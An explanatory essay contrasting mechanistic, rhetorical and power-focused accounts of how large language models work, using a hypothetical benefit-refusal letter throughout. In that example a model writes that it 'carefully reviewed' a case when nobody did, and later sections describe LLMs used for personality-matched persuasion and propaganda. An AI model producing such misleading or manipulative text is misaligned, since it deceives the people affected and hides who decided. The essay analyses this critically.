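# Rhetoric, Power and Mechanism: Rival Explanations of Large Language Models

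## Language models, rhetoric and three meanings of "how it works"

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Engineers make one by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network, a large web of simple calculations, until it predicts well across an enormous collection of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. People use them to draft letters, write software, summarise legal documents and ask about medical symptoms.

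Scholars disagree about what kind of explanation large language models (LLMs) need. Some treat an LLM as a machine for rhetoric, the art of persuasive speech, and explain it by how its words affect an audience. Others argue that LLMs mainly concentrate control and make that concentration appear legitimate, so understanding them requires studying the institutions that own and use them. Interpretability researchers trace the steps inside the network that lead to a given output. All three groups try to explain how language models work, but they disagree partly because they mean different things by "how it works".

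### Next-token prediction

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are a single token, while rarer ones consist of several. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate the usual way of building the vocabulary with the string abcababc. The most frequent neighbouring pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, which gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On internet text, the same procedure yields a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens.

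Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token in position $t$, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives "Your" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of a letter, "claim" 0.4 after "Your", "is" 0.3 after "Your claim", and "refused" 0.1 after "Your claim is". The probability of all four words together is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.006. If the last word is instead "purple", with a probability of one in a million, the result falls to 0.00000006. The program writes by drawing a token from the distribution, adding it to the text, and computing a new distribution for the longer text.

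The probabilities come from pretraining. The network receives real text, and for each position the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total penalty. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta trained its LLaMA-3 models this way on about 15 trillion tokens. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the preceding tokens come from the corpus during training but from the model's own output during use. An early choice therefore constrains everything after it. For example, a letter that opens with "We are pleased" has to continue differently from one that opens with "We regret".

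The idea is older than computers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Andrey Markov and then to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who used a look-up table showing which characters tend to follow the previous few. Such a table is useless for any sequence its makers never counted. A neural network turns each token into a point in a high-dimensional space, which lets it interpolate. It can therefore assign sensible probabilities to the next token, even after sentences nobody has written before.

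The product rule is an identity of probability theory. It holds for any distribution over texts, including that of a writer who only writes the truth, so it does not explain how the network arrives at its probabilities or show how good they are. The left-to-right order is also optional. Diffusion language models refine a whole block of text at once, although *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes token-by-token modelling as the mainstream scheme in state-of-the-art LLMs.

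A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, and it may continue a question with another question. Developers make it more useful through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good responses, on people's preferences between responses, or on automatic checks. This shifts the probabilities towards the kind of answer they want, but the model still produces the answer one token at a time. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) uses the same product formula as before, except that every factor also depends on the user's prompt.

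### Rhetoric in Plato and Aristotle

Plato set out the classic case against rhetoric in the *Gorgias*, a dialogue in which Socrates questions Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking. Gorgias defines his art as the ability to persuade judges in the courts, statesmen in the council and citizens in the assembly. He boasts that he has persuaded patients to take their medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that if a doctor and an orator competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would win.

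Socrates answers that people who have learnt something and people who merely believe it have both been persuaded, but that there must be two kinds of persuasion, since belief can be false and knowledge cannot. A speaker in court produces belief without knowledge, because he cannot teach a large crowd about right and wrong in the short time available. Later, against Gorgias's follower Polus, Socrates denies that rhetoric is an art at all. He calls it a knack for giving pleasure and says it stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. A cook would beat a doctor if the jury were children. For Socrates, a knack is something a person can exercise without being able to explain why it succeeds.

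Aristotle, Plato's student, begins his reply in the *Rhetoric* by defining rhetoric as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". A speaker can have this skill and still fail to persuade an audience, just as a good doctor can treat a patient well who never recovers. This answers the charge that rhetoric is a mere knack because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains, a method for explaining why some things persuade and others do not has a claim to be an art.

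Aristotle concedes more to the charge that rhetoric works without knowledge. Courts and assemblies deliberate about things that could be otherwise, where proof is rarely available, and some people cannot be instructed. A speaker has to begin from what the audience already accepts. Aristotle admits that an unjust person can do harm with this power, but says the same is true of strength, health, wealth and generalship. He also thinks that what is true is practically always easier to prove and to believe. That last claim is an assumption about audiences, and Plato's example of the cook gives reason to doubt it.

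Aristotle names three means of persuasion that speakers can build into a speech, illustrated here with appeals to Gorgias's reluctant patient. Ethos is the credibility that the speech itself gives the speaker ("I have treated this fever for twenty years"). Pathos is the feeling the speech stirs in the listener ("Think of your children without you"). Logos is the proof, or apparent proof, in the words ("Most people who take this recover, so you probably will").

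The main form of logos is the enthymeme, a short deduction for a public audience. Aristotle's example is that Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, "for he has been victor in the Olympic games." Everyone knows the Olympic prize is a crown, so the hearer adds that step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what matters is that an enthymeme argues from things the audience accepts and stays short enough to follow. It may leave out a step, but the encyclopedia rejects the definition in many handbooks of an enthymeme as a syllogism with a premise missing.

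A topos, or commonplace, is a pattern that yields many such arguments. "If even the gods are not omniscient, certainly human beings are not" follows the pattern that if those most likely to have a quality lack it, those less likely to have it lack it too. So does "if the ministry's own lawyers cannot follow this form, claimants cannot". Earlier teachers had used the word for ready-made passages to drop into a speech. Aristotle thought this was poor instruction, like teaching shoemaking by handing out finished shoes. He was also wary of material that fits too many occasions. Praising Achilles as a demigod, for example, would suit Diomede equally well, whereas only Achilles killed Hector.

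Hollis Robbins, who begins a college course on LLMs with Aristotle, connects the two halves of this history. In *Aristotle and AI*, Robbins (2026) writes that persuasion can be thought of as "social next-word prediction". The comparison works up to a point, since orator and model both draw on what people usually say and expect to hear. But the orator is predicting a listener's judgement, while pretraining fits a model only to the next piece of text, so a very probable sentence may persuade nobody. Robbins notes part of this difference, observing that a student who writes knows who the reader is and what that person already expects. Post-training narrows the gap somewhat, because it can use readers' reactions to adjust the model's probabilities.

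### One letter, three questions

Suppose a housing-benefit office uses an LLM to draft its refusals. A caseworker types in a claimant's name, the household's income for March, the income limit and the word "refuse". The model produces: "After carefully reviewing your circumstances, we are unable to award housing support, because your household income in March was above the limit. We understand that this will be disappointing. You may ask for a review within 30 days." The caseworker reads it, changes nothing and sends it. The household was £40 over the limit because of a one-off payment, and nobody has carefully reviewed the claimant's circumstances.

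An engineer who asks how this works wants to know how the prompt, the parameters and the draws from each distribution produced these words. "Carefully reviewing" probably appears because refusal letters in the training text often contain such phrases; nothing in the prompt records a review. The engineer can test guesses of this kind, for example by lowering the March income in the prompt until it is under the limit, keeping the word "refuse", and running the model again. If the new letter still gives the claimant's income as the reason, the income figure was not what led the model to cite income. Interpretability researchers also look inside the model for the features and circuits, the internal parts and connections, that carried out the computation.

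An adviser at a tenants' charity instead wants to know why people who get this letter so seldom appeal. The vocabulary of the *Rhetoric* is useful here. The mention of a careful review supplies ethos, and the expression of sympathy appeals to pathos. The reason for the refusal is an enthymeme: the income was above the limit, so there is no award. The reader fills in the missing premise that nobody above the limit can qualify. If the rules make an exception for one-off payments, that premise is false, and the claimant has supplied it against her own interest. Even without access to the network, the adviser could test whether the sympathy matters by persuading the office to leave that sentence out of a random half of its letters and comparing how many requests for review each half produces.

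It is less clear whose ethos this is. In *Rhetoric and Generative AI*, Markus Gottschling, a rhetorician at Tübingen, describes writing with an LLM as a "double articulation" in which human intention and machine probability shape each other. In the letter, the caseworker supplied the refusal and the model supplied the wording that expresses regret, but the claimant can't tell which part came from which. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) argue in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that machine-written text can pass as neutral because it appears to have no origin or motive. That is plausible for a chatbot's answer on a bare screen, but less so for a letter under an official crest, because the reader already has an author in mind and may distrust it.

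A legislator who asks how the system works is asking about the office. How many caseworkers does it still employ? Who wrote the model's standing instructions, and can the person who sends the letter overrule them? When a claimant complains, does a manager defend the decision or point to the software? Lodoen and Orchard borrow a version of this question from Ian Bogost, a scholar of video games and media, for whom asking how social systems work means taking them apart to see "what logics motivate their human actors". The evidence is in budgets, staffing records, contracts and appeal rates. A further problem, about functional explanation, is whether the effects on the office can also explain the machine or why the office bought it.

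The three inquiries are easy to separate. If the benefit office replaced the LLM with a 1990s mail-merge template containing the same sentences, the account of how the words came about would change completely, but their effect on the claimant would hardly change. If the tenants' charity were instead given the LLM, with every parameter unchanged, and used it to write appeals, the benefit office would face more challenges than before. So a correct description of the network does not settle what the system does to claimants, nor does one of the office reveal how the network selected "unable".

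They can still be linked. If benefit offices gave high ratings to letters that drew few complaints, and the developer trains the model further on those highly rated drafts, then the offices' wish to avoid complaints becomes one of the causes of the model's probabilities. Anyone who claims such a link should explain who gave the ratings, what they rewarded, and how much the output changed.

### Rhetoric by AI and rhetoric about AI

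The refusal letter is rhetoric by AI, because a model produced the persuasive words. When the software company tells the ministry that its product is impartial, or a minister repeats this in a speech, that is rhetoric about AI, which people were producing long before LLMs could write letters. The two need separate evidence, because a company may oversell a model whose letters persuade nobody, or accurately describe one whose letters are very persuasive.

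Critics also produce rhetoric about AI, and they often arrive at it by explaining tokens. For example, Choong's *How Does Generative AI Work?*, a chapter in a rhetoric textbook that draws on several other teachers' materials, explains tokenisation competently and then shows the output of a small model trained on Harry Potter, in which someone "never mimmed Harry" and a cloak is "nightmare bad". It concludes from this that a true sentence from an LLM is partly luck, because "The system makes up true sentences the same way it makes up nonsense", and that readers should not trust it.

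The quoted sentence is correct that every token, in a true sentence or a false one, is drawn from a probability distribution. But a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after "The capital of France is" draws tokens the same way as a model that gives it 0.01, and only the second is likely to give a wrong answer. How far to trust a model depends on these probabilities, and finding them requires testing that model. A toy model trained on a few novels is poor evidence about a network trained on trillions of tokens. The chapter also asserts that "no research field has promised so much and delivered so little as AI". This is wrong about systems that now write working software, and it would not follow from next-token prediction even if it were right.

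A single sentence can belong to both kinds. Suppose the model had added to its letter, "Our AI system has assessed your claim objectively." The model wrote the line, and if it persuades anyone, it does so by making the office seem more credible. The line is also a statement about AI, the kind the company's sales staff might make. To find out whether it is true, someone would have to re-decide a sample of claims under the rules and count how often the office had been wrong.

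## The view that language models work by rhetoric

Rhetorical analysis can find ethos and an enthymeme in a refusal letter. Some scholars go further and claim that rhetoric also describes how an LLM came to write the letter. They think the model composes much as a trained orator does, by drawing on what people usually say on such occasions and fitting it to the case. Later training then teaches it what an audience likes. Leif Weatherby, a professor of German at New York University, gives the fullest theory of this kind in his book *Language Machines* (2025).

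### Weatherby's argument

Weatherby starts from structuralism, the school of linguistics built on Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. In the refusal letter, "unable" means what it does partly because the office could have written "unwilling".

Weatherby argues that an LLM is a working example of this idea. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in Programmable Mutter's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* that the network holds numbers summarising how pieces of text relate to one another, and that nothing in those numbers connects the word "rent" to anybody's actual rent. If a program built this way can write coherent prose about rent, then relations between signs are enough to generate language. Weatherby's claim goes beyond analogy. According to Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language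 Machines*, the book's core claim is that language and computation share common processes, and that these are made visible for the first time by the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs.

Weatherby concludes that language in general is "first generative and only second communicative and referential". Most theories of meaning, he says, assume a "ladder of reference" that ends in the physical world. He wants to give up the assumption that reference comes first, but he accepts that there is a world and that people use words to talk about it.

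This step is the most open to doubt. The people who wrote the training text were mostly writing about things in the world. For example, officials wrote "above the limit" in letters to households whose incomes were above the limit, so the statistics of their letters carry information about incomes and rules. An LLM's success shows that a learner can produce language without direct contact with the world if it has a vast amount of text by writers who had that contact. Reference to the world could still have given that text its structure.

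Weatherby also draws on the linguist Roman Jakobson, who used "poetic function" for language that draws attention to its own form, as a rhyme or a slogan does. Weatherby calls the stored relations inside an LLM a "poetic heat map". A prompt activates some regions of the map more than others, and the model picks the next word from those regions, given the topic, the neighbouring words and the task. In his view, a model can write poetry in the sense of language in new forms, but only a person can write a poem, which "unites poetry with an intention".

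Weatherby also uses the heat map to explain why he thinks models produce ideology. He asked an LLM about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a much-debated book by Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, and got an accurate summary. When he asked about a colleague's book that connects Adorno's circle with mathematics, its answers kept including the claim that mathematics is "socially constructed", which the colleague does not believe. Weatherby guesses that few people have written about this combination of topics, and that those who have are mainly scholars who do hold that view and far-right writers who accuse Adorno's circle of relativism. The model returned the claims that usually appear with those words, a bundle Weatherby calls a "semantic package".

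Errors like this can show a researcher which ideas a culture habitually joins together. They can also pass unnoticed, and every refusal letter that treats an income figure as decisive makes that assumption seem a little more natural. Weatherby therefore wants to revive rhetoric as the study of how such patterns shape a society, and to include the mathematics of text in it. His explanation of the Adorno error is a guess, but part of it would be easy to test. A researcher could replace "mathematics" with "music" in the prompt to see whether the false claim disappears, then search a training corpus for the texts he suspects.

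Programmable Mutter also reports the conclusion that fears of AI pursuing its own ends rest on a confusion, because a language can have biases but cannot have goals. The argument would be stronger if LLMs were only models of language, but developers also train them on rewards for completing tasks. Whether that training produces something that behaves like a goal depends on the reward and the network, so Saussure's theory of signs can't settle it.

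Kirschenbaum, a scholar of digital text, admires Weatherby's book but finds it dense and selective. He notes that it omits aphasia and other speech disorders, which might have helped its aim of making language look strange. The omission is odd because the book draws heavily on Jakobson, who based his theory of metaphor partly on aphasic patients. Kirschenbaum also objects that the book seems to treat Indo-European languages as representative of all language, and that its examples come only from English and German. A defender of Weatherby could answer that the same network design also handles Chinese and Turkish, but this supports the theory only if the theory predicts something about those languages that a rival theory would not.

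In *Language Machines*, Weatherby writes that LLMs caught the humanities "flat-footed" for lack of theory. *Metacognitive Text Organization* (2025) makes a different complaint about the book from within rhetoric, arguing that rhetoric and semiotics (the study of signs) already have the necessary concepts and that scholars have just been slow to apply them.

### Reasoning with words

In October 2026 Weatherby extended his argument to reasoning. In the abstract of a Princeton lecture, which appears in the Center for Digital Humanities' *How to Reason with Words*, he argues that if LLMs can reason, their reason must come from words. He says that poetics and rhetoric play the leading part in it, ahead of deduction and induction. He warns that "metaphor too easily slides into metaphysics". For example, someone who compares a government to a household may conclude that governments must never borrow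 to pay their bills, using the comparison as a premise without defending it.

Some of the best support for this view comes from the way models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) notes that these steps often include lines such as "Wait, that's not right, let me recompute". Such lines have the form of epanorthosis, the classical figure in which speakers correct what they have just said. Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, observed that a show of second thoughts makes a speaker seem less calculating to a judge. In an LLM, the same words affect the calculation by making a different answer more probable.

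Still, people also carry out deductions in words, so a model that reasons in text could be following either rhetorical association or logical form. One way to test which is to change a familiar problem so that the usual answer no longer follows from the premises. A model that still gives the usual answer is relying on rhetorical association. Formal proofs, which a program checks line by line, are the hardest case for Weatherby's claim.

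### Commonplaces as probable continuations

Gottschling gives the rhetorical view a history that consists largely of machines. In the thirteenth century the Majorcan theologian Ramon Llull built a device of rotating discs, marked with divine attributes and logical operators, that generated arguments for converting unbelievers. In 1512 Erasmus published a textbook on copia, or abundance of expression, with 195 variations on the sentence "Your letter pleased me greatly". In 1959 Theo Lutz wrote a computer program that could generate over four million sentences from sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives, mostly taken from Kafka's *The Castle*. In this history rhetoric looks like an early artificial intelligence, a set of procedures that students could follow to produce speech on any subject. They could do so even if they knew nothing about the subject, which is what Descartes complained about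 in Llull's method.

These earlier systems recombined parts by rules a person had written, and Gottschling regards the step from them to neural networks as a qualitative leap. In any case, a shared ancestry with Llull's discs wouldn't show that LLMs use commonplaces. The arithmetic of next-token prediction gives a more direct reason to think they do.

Suppose the training text includes 1,000 refusal letters containing the words "We understand that this". In 600 of them the sentence ends "will be disappointing", and in the other 400 it ends with a different detail specific to each household. A model that fits these letters as well as possible gives the stock ending a probability of 0.6 and each specific ending 0.001. The stock ending is 600 times as probable as any other because it suits every refusal, while "leaves you without a room for your mother" suits only one. Aristotle distrusted such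 all-purpose material, but pretraining rewards it whenever the earlier text gives no reason to prefer something more specific.

The method of drawing tokens can widen the gap. Developers often set a parameter called temperature below 1, which favours whatever is already probable. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If we treat each ending as a single token, squaring gives the stock phrase a weight of 0.36 and the other 400 endings a combined weight of 0.0004. The stock phrase will then appear in about 99.9% of letters, although only 60% of the human writers used it. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the model would write one of the other endings 40% of the time, but the details would come from other people's letters, so the claimant's letter might mention a mother she does not have.

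A commonplace in Aristotle's sense is a pattern with room for new material, and LLMs seem to handle these too. If the caseworker had told the model about the one-off payment, a sentence about that payment could have become more probable than the stock phrase. *Metacognitive Text Organization* describes how much of a response the prompt determines in advance. When a user asks whether some information about heat pumps is accurate, the wording already indicates that the answer should be about heat pumps, be stated as fact, give reasons and settle the question. The paper counts any system that can adjust its text to a situation like this as a rhetorical agent, whether or not it intends anything. By that standard an LLM is a rhetorical agent but a mail-merge template is not, because the template produces the same sentences whatever the claimant's circumstances.

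### Machine learning as an argument

In his 2024 talk *The Rhetoric of Machine Learning*, Robert Williamson, who studies the theory of machine learning at Tübingen, calls the LLM a "cliché generator" because its outputs are the most likely ones under its model of the training text (Williamson, 2024). This is only roughly right, because ordinary sampling often produces less likely text, and the most likely sentence after a detailed prompt may be one that nobody has written before. The description fits the output from a caseworker's five-word prompt better than the output from a ten-page case file.

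Williamson's main argument is about machine learning as a field. He says its researchers practise "anti-rhetoric", which means persuading people while denying that they are doing so. They call their results "data-driven", as if the data alone had produced them. But every argument starts from something the speaker chooses not to question, and in machine learning that is the data. Williamson also finds an enthymeme here, with the unstated premise that the data consists of independent draws from a single probability distribution. In practice, researchers often use whatever data they could find. He cites a Facebook survey on vaccination that had 250,000 respondents but was about as informative as a random sample of ten.

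He also thinks the field offers weak warrants, meaning grounds that entitle someone to rely on a claim. Developers often cite a benchmark score, which measures a model's average performance on one set of questions, but a claimant needs to know about her own case. The same problem arises when a program reports that an applicant "has a probability" of defaulting, since that number depends on which group the programmers compared the applicant with. He says LLMs offer "next to nothing in terms of warrants" for what they write. That is now too strong, because some models search the web and link to sources that readers can open. But a link supports only the sentence beside it and gives no reason to trust the model's choice of what to mention.

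Williamson (2026) develops the talk into a paper, *The rhetoric of machine learning*. He argues that machine learning is "inherently rhetorical" and examines a common business model that he calls "manipulation as a service". His general argument does not depend on language. It applies equally to a program that ranks college applicants without writing any text, so it cannot explain why LLMs are so fluent.

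Weatherby locates rhetoric in the relations between words that a model has absorbed, whereas Gottschling locates it in the exchange between user and chatbot. In his account, a reader glances at a reply, finds it coherent and takes it as probably true, while pulsing dots, polite phrases and "I think" suggest that someone is there. If an office had a model write a thousand letters that nobody read, Weatherby would still have something to study, but Gottschling would have very little. Williamson would ask what evidence the office had relied on when it bought the model.

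Gottschling also reports that people who catch a chatbot making serious errors in their own field go back to trusting it in fields they don't know. He bases this on observations from training sessions for students, scientists and university staff. The claim needs confirming in a controlled experiment, which could show experts errors in their own subject and then measure how often they check answers in another.

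### Training on an audience

Lodoen and Orchard find persuasion elsewhere, in the procedure that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, people rate or compare the model's responses. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjusts the LLM to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score far more text than people could.

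The reward model usually relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If two responses to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Suppose that three-quarters of raters prefer the refusal letter with its sentence of sympathy to the same letter without it. The formula then scores the sympathetic letter higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Training finds such scores with the same kind of penalty as pretraining, applied here to predictions of a person's choice. The score does not record the raters' reasons, which may have been that the letter seemed kinder, clearer or simply longer.

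When the developer adjusts the LLM to earn higher scores, a further penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original probabilities. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, $x$ the prompt and $y$ a response, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first factor reflects what the old model would have written, and the second reflects what raters like. Suppose the old model was equally likely to write either letter. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of the sympathetic version triple, so it appears 75% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds rise ninefold and it appears 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, it appears almost 99% of the time, even though a quarter of raters preferred the other letter.

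Rhetoric therefore fits this stage of training better than it fits pretraining, but the audience is a particular group of raters. Lodoen and Orchard report that half of OpenAI's early crowd workers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, while Anthropic's were largely white. They also report that the agreement rate was 76% among OpenAI's raters for GPT-3, who were selected for agreeing with one another, and 63% among Anthropic's, who were selected for writing skill. Companies also ask ordinary users to pick the better of two answers. A claimant who receives a refusal letter may not belong to any of these groups, and so may be reading prose shaped to please other people.

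Preferring an answer is also different from being persuaded by it. Developers ask raters to reward responses that are helpful, honest and harmless, and a rater may choose an answer because she has checked it. In Plato's example, the cook beats the doctor because the jury are children. Pharmacists judging the dose of a medicine would vote differently, and a model trained on their votes would learn different habits. Some post-training uses no raters, for example when a program tests whether the model's code runs, and the comparison with an orator is much less useful there.

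### Counting figures of speech

If training magnifies the tastes of raters, models should use some figures of speech more than people do. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) looked for such differences in 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 for outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, non-experts wrote 75, and four LLMs wrote the other 75 on questions taken from the experts' topics. The human texts all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bakhshi prompted the LLMs to write about 1,500 words, take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Another LLM then marked each rhetorical device, such as the tricolon, a run of three parallel phrases like "parsimonious, falsifiable, and empirically grounded".

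| Average per text | Experts | Non-experts | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricolons | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Explicit self-corrections | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Sentences | 92.8 | 96.7 | 104.7 |

The LLMs used almost twice as many tricolons as the experts in total, and about 1.7 times as many per sentence. They used fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. Bakhshi suggests that a tricolon can go almost anywhere, whereas a rhetorical question works only where the writer can count on the reader's answer. The spacing of the devices supports this, since experts tended to cluster them at particular points while the LLMs spread them more evenly.

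The prompt may explain part of the result. The LLMs had instructions to take a clear position, which gives an author less reason to ask questions, and the magazine writers did not. The LLMs also ended 24% of their essays on an open question, compared with 2.7% for experts, as one might expect, since the prompt asked for honest uncertainty. Bakhshi did not systematically check the LLM's annotations against human readers. The four models did not differ significantly, but two of them contributed only 12 and 13 essays, too few to rule out sizeable differences.

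Boggia counted how often emphatic corrections such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" appeared in several genres. Three sizes of Claude from one model family used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for human orators. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, compared with 8.2 for people. So the popular belief that chatbots always overuse this construction is wrong for at least one genre, and the models used it most in speeches, where a speaker would be trying to move a crowd. The evidence is tentative because the human speeches came from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, each group of speeches supplied fewer than twenty passages, and neither difference would survive a strict correction for the number of genres tested.

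For evidence about the cause, Boggia cites Reinhart and colleagues, who found that models trained to follow instructions differed from human style more than models that had only been pretrained, as the preference-training account would predict. But "trained to follow instructions" covers several procedures, and Boggia did not compare the same model before and after training on raters' preferences.

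Models can also change their rhetoric on request. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut the emphatic correction by between half and three-quarters. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, gave LLMs propaganda tasks and found that they used loaded language, name-calling, flag-waving and appeals to fear. Further training greatly reduced all of these. Models that can adopt a style and drop it again have, in a practical sense, learnt something about rhetoric. To test whether the figures contribute to anything else the models do, an experimenter could train a model to stop using tricolons and then see whether it translates or calculates any worse. Testing whether the figures change readers' minds would require trials with readers.

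### Parrots and bullshit

Two better-known descriptions of LLMs sound like the rhetorical view. In 2021, the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", arguing that a model's text has no communicative intent because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Other critics call the output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. *Towards Rhetorical AI Literacy* adopts the second description, on the grounds that a model produces merely plausible statements.

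The opening of the refusal letter, "After carefully reviewing your circumstances", shows how the three differ. On Bender's argument, no one meant anything by it. On Frankfurt's definition, it is bullshit because it was written with no regard for whether a review had taken place. On the rhetorical account, it serves the letter by making the office look conscientious. All three can be right about this phrase, but in other cases only some of them apply. A true and carefully checked letter would not be bullshit, yet it would still need an order, a tone and a reason the claimant could accept.

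Hinton and Weatherby disagree with Bender about whether communication requires a speaker with intentions. Hinton, in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, objects that this view of communication "is asserted rather than argued for". If we define communication as something that happens between humans, a chatbot cannot communicate, but only because of the definition. Weatherby rejects the requirement because in his theory signs have meaning through one another. His opponents can fairly reply that the claimant wants to know what the office meant, and that she can't hold a pattern of signs to a promise as she could a person. The word "stochastic" also has a history in rhetoric. Greek writers applied it to arts such as medicine and navigation, whose practitioners aim at a result they can't guarantee.

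The charge of bullshit depends more on how a particular model was trained. Pretraining penalises a false sentence only so far as it is improbable in the corpus, and raters penalise only the falsehoods they notice. Writers and raters both care about truth to some degree, so truth has some influence on both processes. A test can measure how much of that influence carries over to the output. For the refusal letter, a tester could give the model a hundred case files, half with a record of a review and half without, and count how often it claims a careful review in each half.

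## The view that language models mainly centralise and justify power

Some critics of AI think LLMs mainly move control towards the organisations that own and use them, and make that control look justified. Suppose a test showed that the letters from the benefit office's model mention a careful review only when a caseworker has done one. The claimant could then believe the opening of her letter, but she might still have nobody to argue with, because the caseworker can say the software wrote it and the software company can say the office made the decision. These critics think that problem matters more than anything in the wording.

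No single author defends the whole argument, but several hold parts of it that fit together:

1. LLMs can produce convincing text very cheaply. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, make this claim about LLMs specifically.
2. Only a few organisations can build the strongest models. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), from a research group that studies the technology industry, makes this case about large-scale AI in general.
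3. Those organisations decide what the models say. Chaudhary and Penn come closest to defending this, again about LLMs.
4. Institutions treat a machine's output as grounds for decisions. Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues this about automated systems of many kinds.
5. The decisions carry authority, but nobody has to answer for them. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, said this about computers, and Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, say something similar about AI.

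On this view, the main effect of LLMs is to centralise and justify power, and their internal workings matter little to understanding them. Ali Alkhatib, who studies how algorithmic systems treat the people subject to them, comes closest to this position in his essay "Defining AI" (2024), though the essay is about AI as a whole.

The claims about institutional decisions and missing accountability would apply equally to a 1970s program that printed "score: 43" beside each claimant's name. Anyone making an argument about LLMs in particular therefore has to show what difference it makes that they produce convincing text cheaply.

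### Four ways to encounter a persuasive model

Chaudhary and Penn point out that LLMs also "prompt back". A reply affects what the user does next, so whoever controls the replies gains some power over the user. They describe four ways people will encounter this power, and they worry mainly that companies will combine them.

The broadest effect is a change in everything people read online. LLMs can "pollute" it with cheaply produced text. John Nay, a machine learning researcher, built a system that reads bills in the US Congress, picks out those relevant to a company, and drafts a letter asking the sponsor for changes. LLMs can also make language more uniform. Chaudhary and Penn draw on the linguist Uwe Poerksen, who wrote about "plastic words" such as "development" and "communication". These words keep the prestige of science after losing any exact meaning, which makes them useful to officials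 who want to clear the way for large projects.

Letters may also become less persuasive if language models make them easy to write. A congressional office that receives ten thousand well-written letters has less reason to treat any of them as a sign of public concern. That would hurt ordinary constituents more than companies that can send a lobbyist in person. Power could still become more concentrated, but the reason would be that letters no longer persuade.

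People also talk to LLMs one to one. In 2023 Meta added chatbots with invented personalities to WhatsApp and Instagram. Serapio-García and colleagues gave LLMs personality tests designed for people, and reported that developers can strengthen or weaken particular traits. Chaudhary and Penn worry that an advertiser or a political campaign could match a chatbot's personality to each user's, since earlier research found that such matching makes messages more persuasive.

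A company can go further and build a model of the user. If it trains an LLM on someone's own writing, the suggestions will sound like things that person would say. Chaudhary and Penn compare this to the "snap to grid" setting in drawing software, which pulls a line to the nearest mark. A tenant who was about to write that her landlord "is breaking the law" might accept "is difficult to reach" because it appeared first. Researchers also ask LLMs to answer surveys as if they were people of a certain age, income and party. Argyle and colleagues, who call these respondents "silicon subjects", spent only $29 on their simulations. The method has known faults, such as GPT-3.5's tendency to answer questions of opinion as though they had one correct answer. Chaudhary and Penn say campaigns may use it anyway because it costs so little.

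Finally, someone could simulate a whole group before trying to influence the real one. Chaudhary and Penn cite a simulated town of 25 characters and a study of 31,764 chatbots on Chirper, a social network without human users. In both, the chatbots showed social behaviour such as passing on information or associating with similar accounts. But this is weak evidence about voters, since nobody compared the simulated town with a real one.

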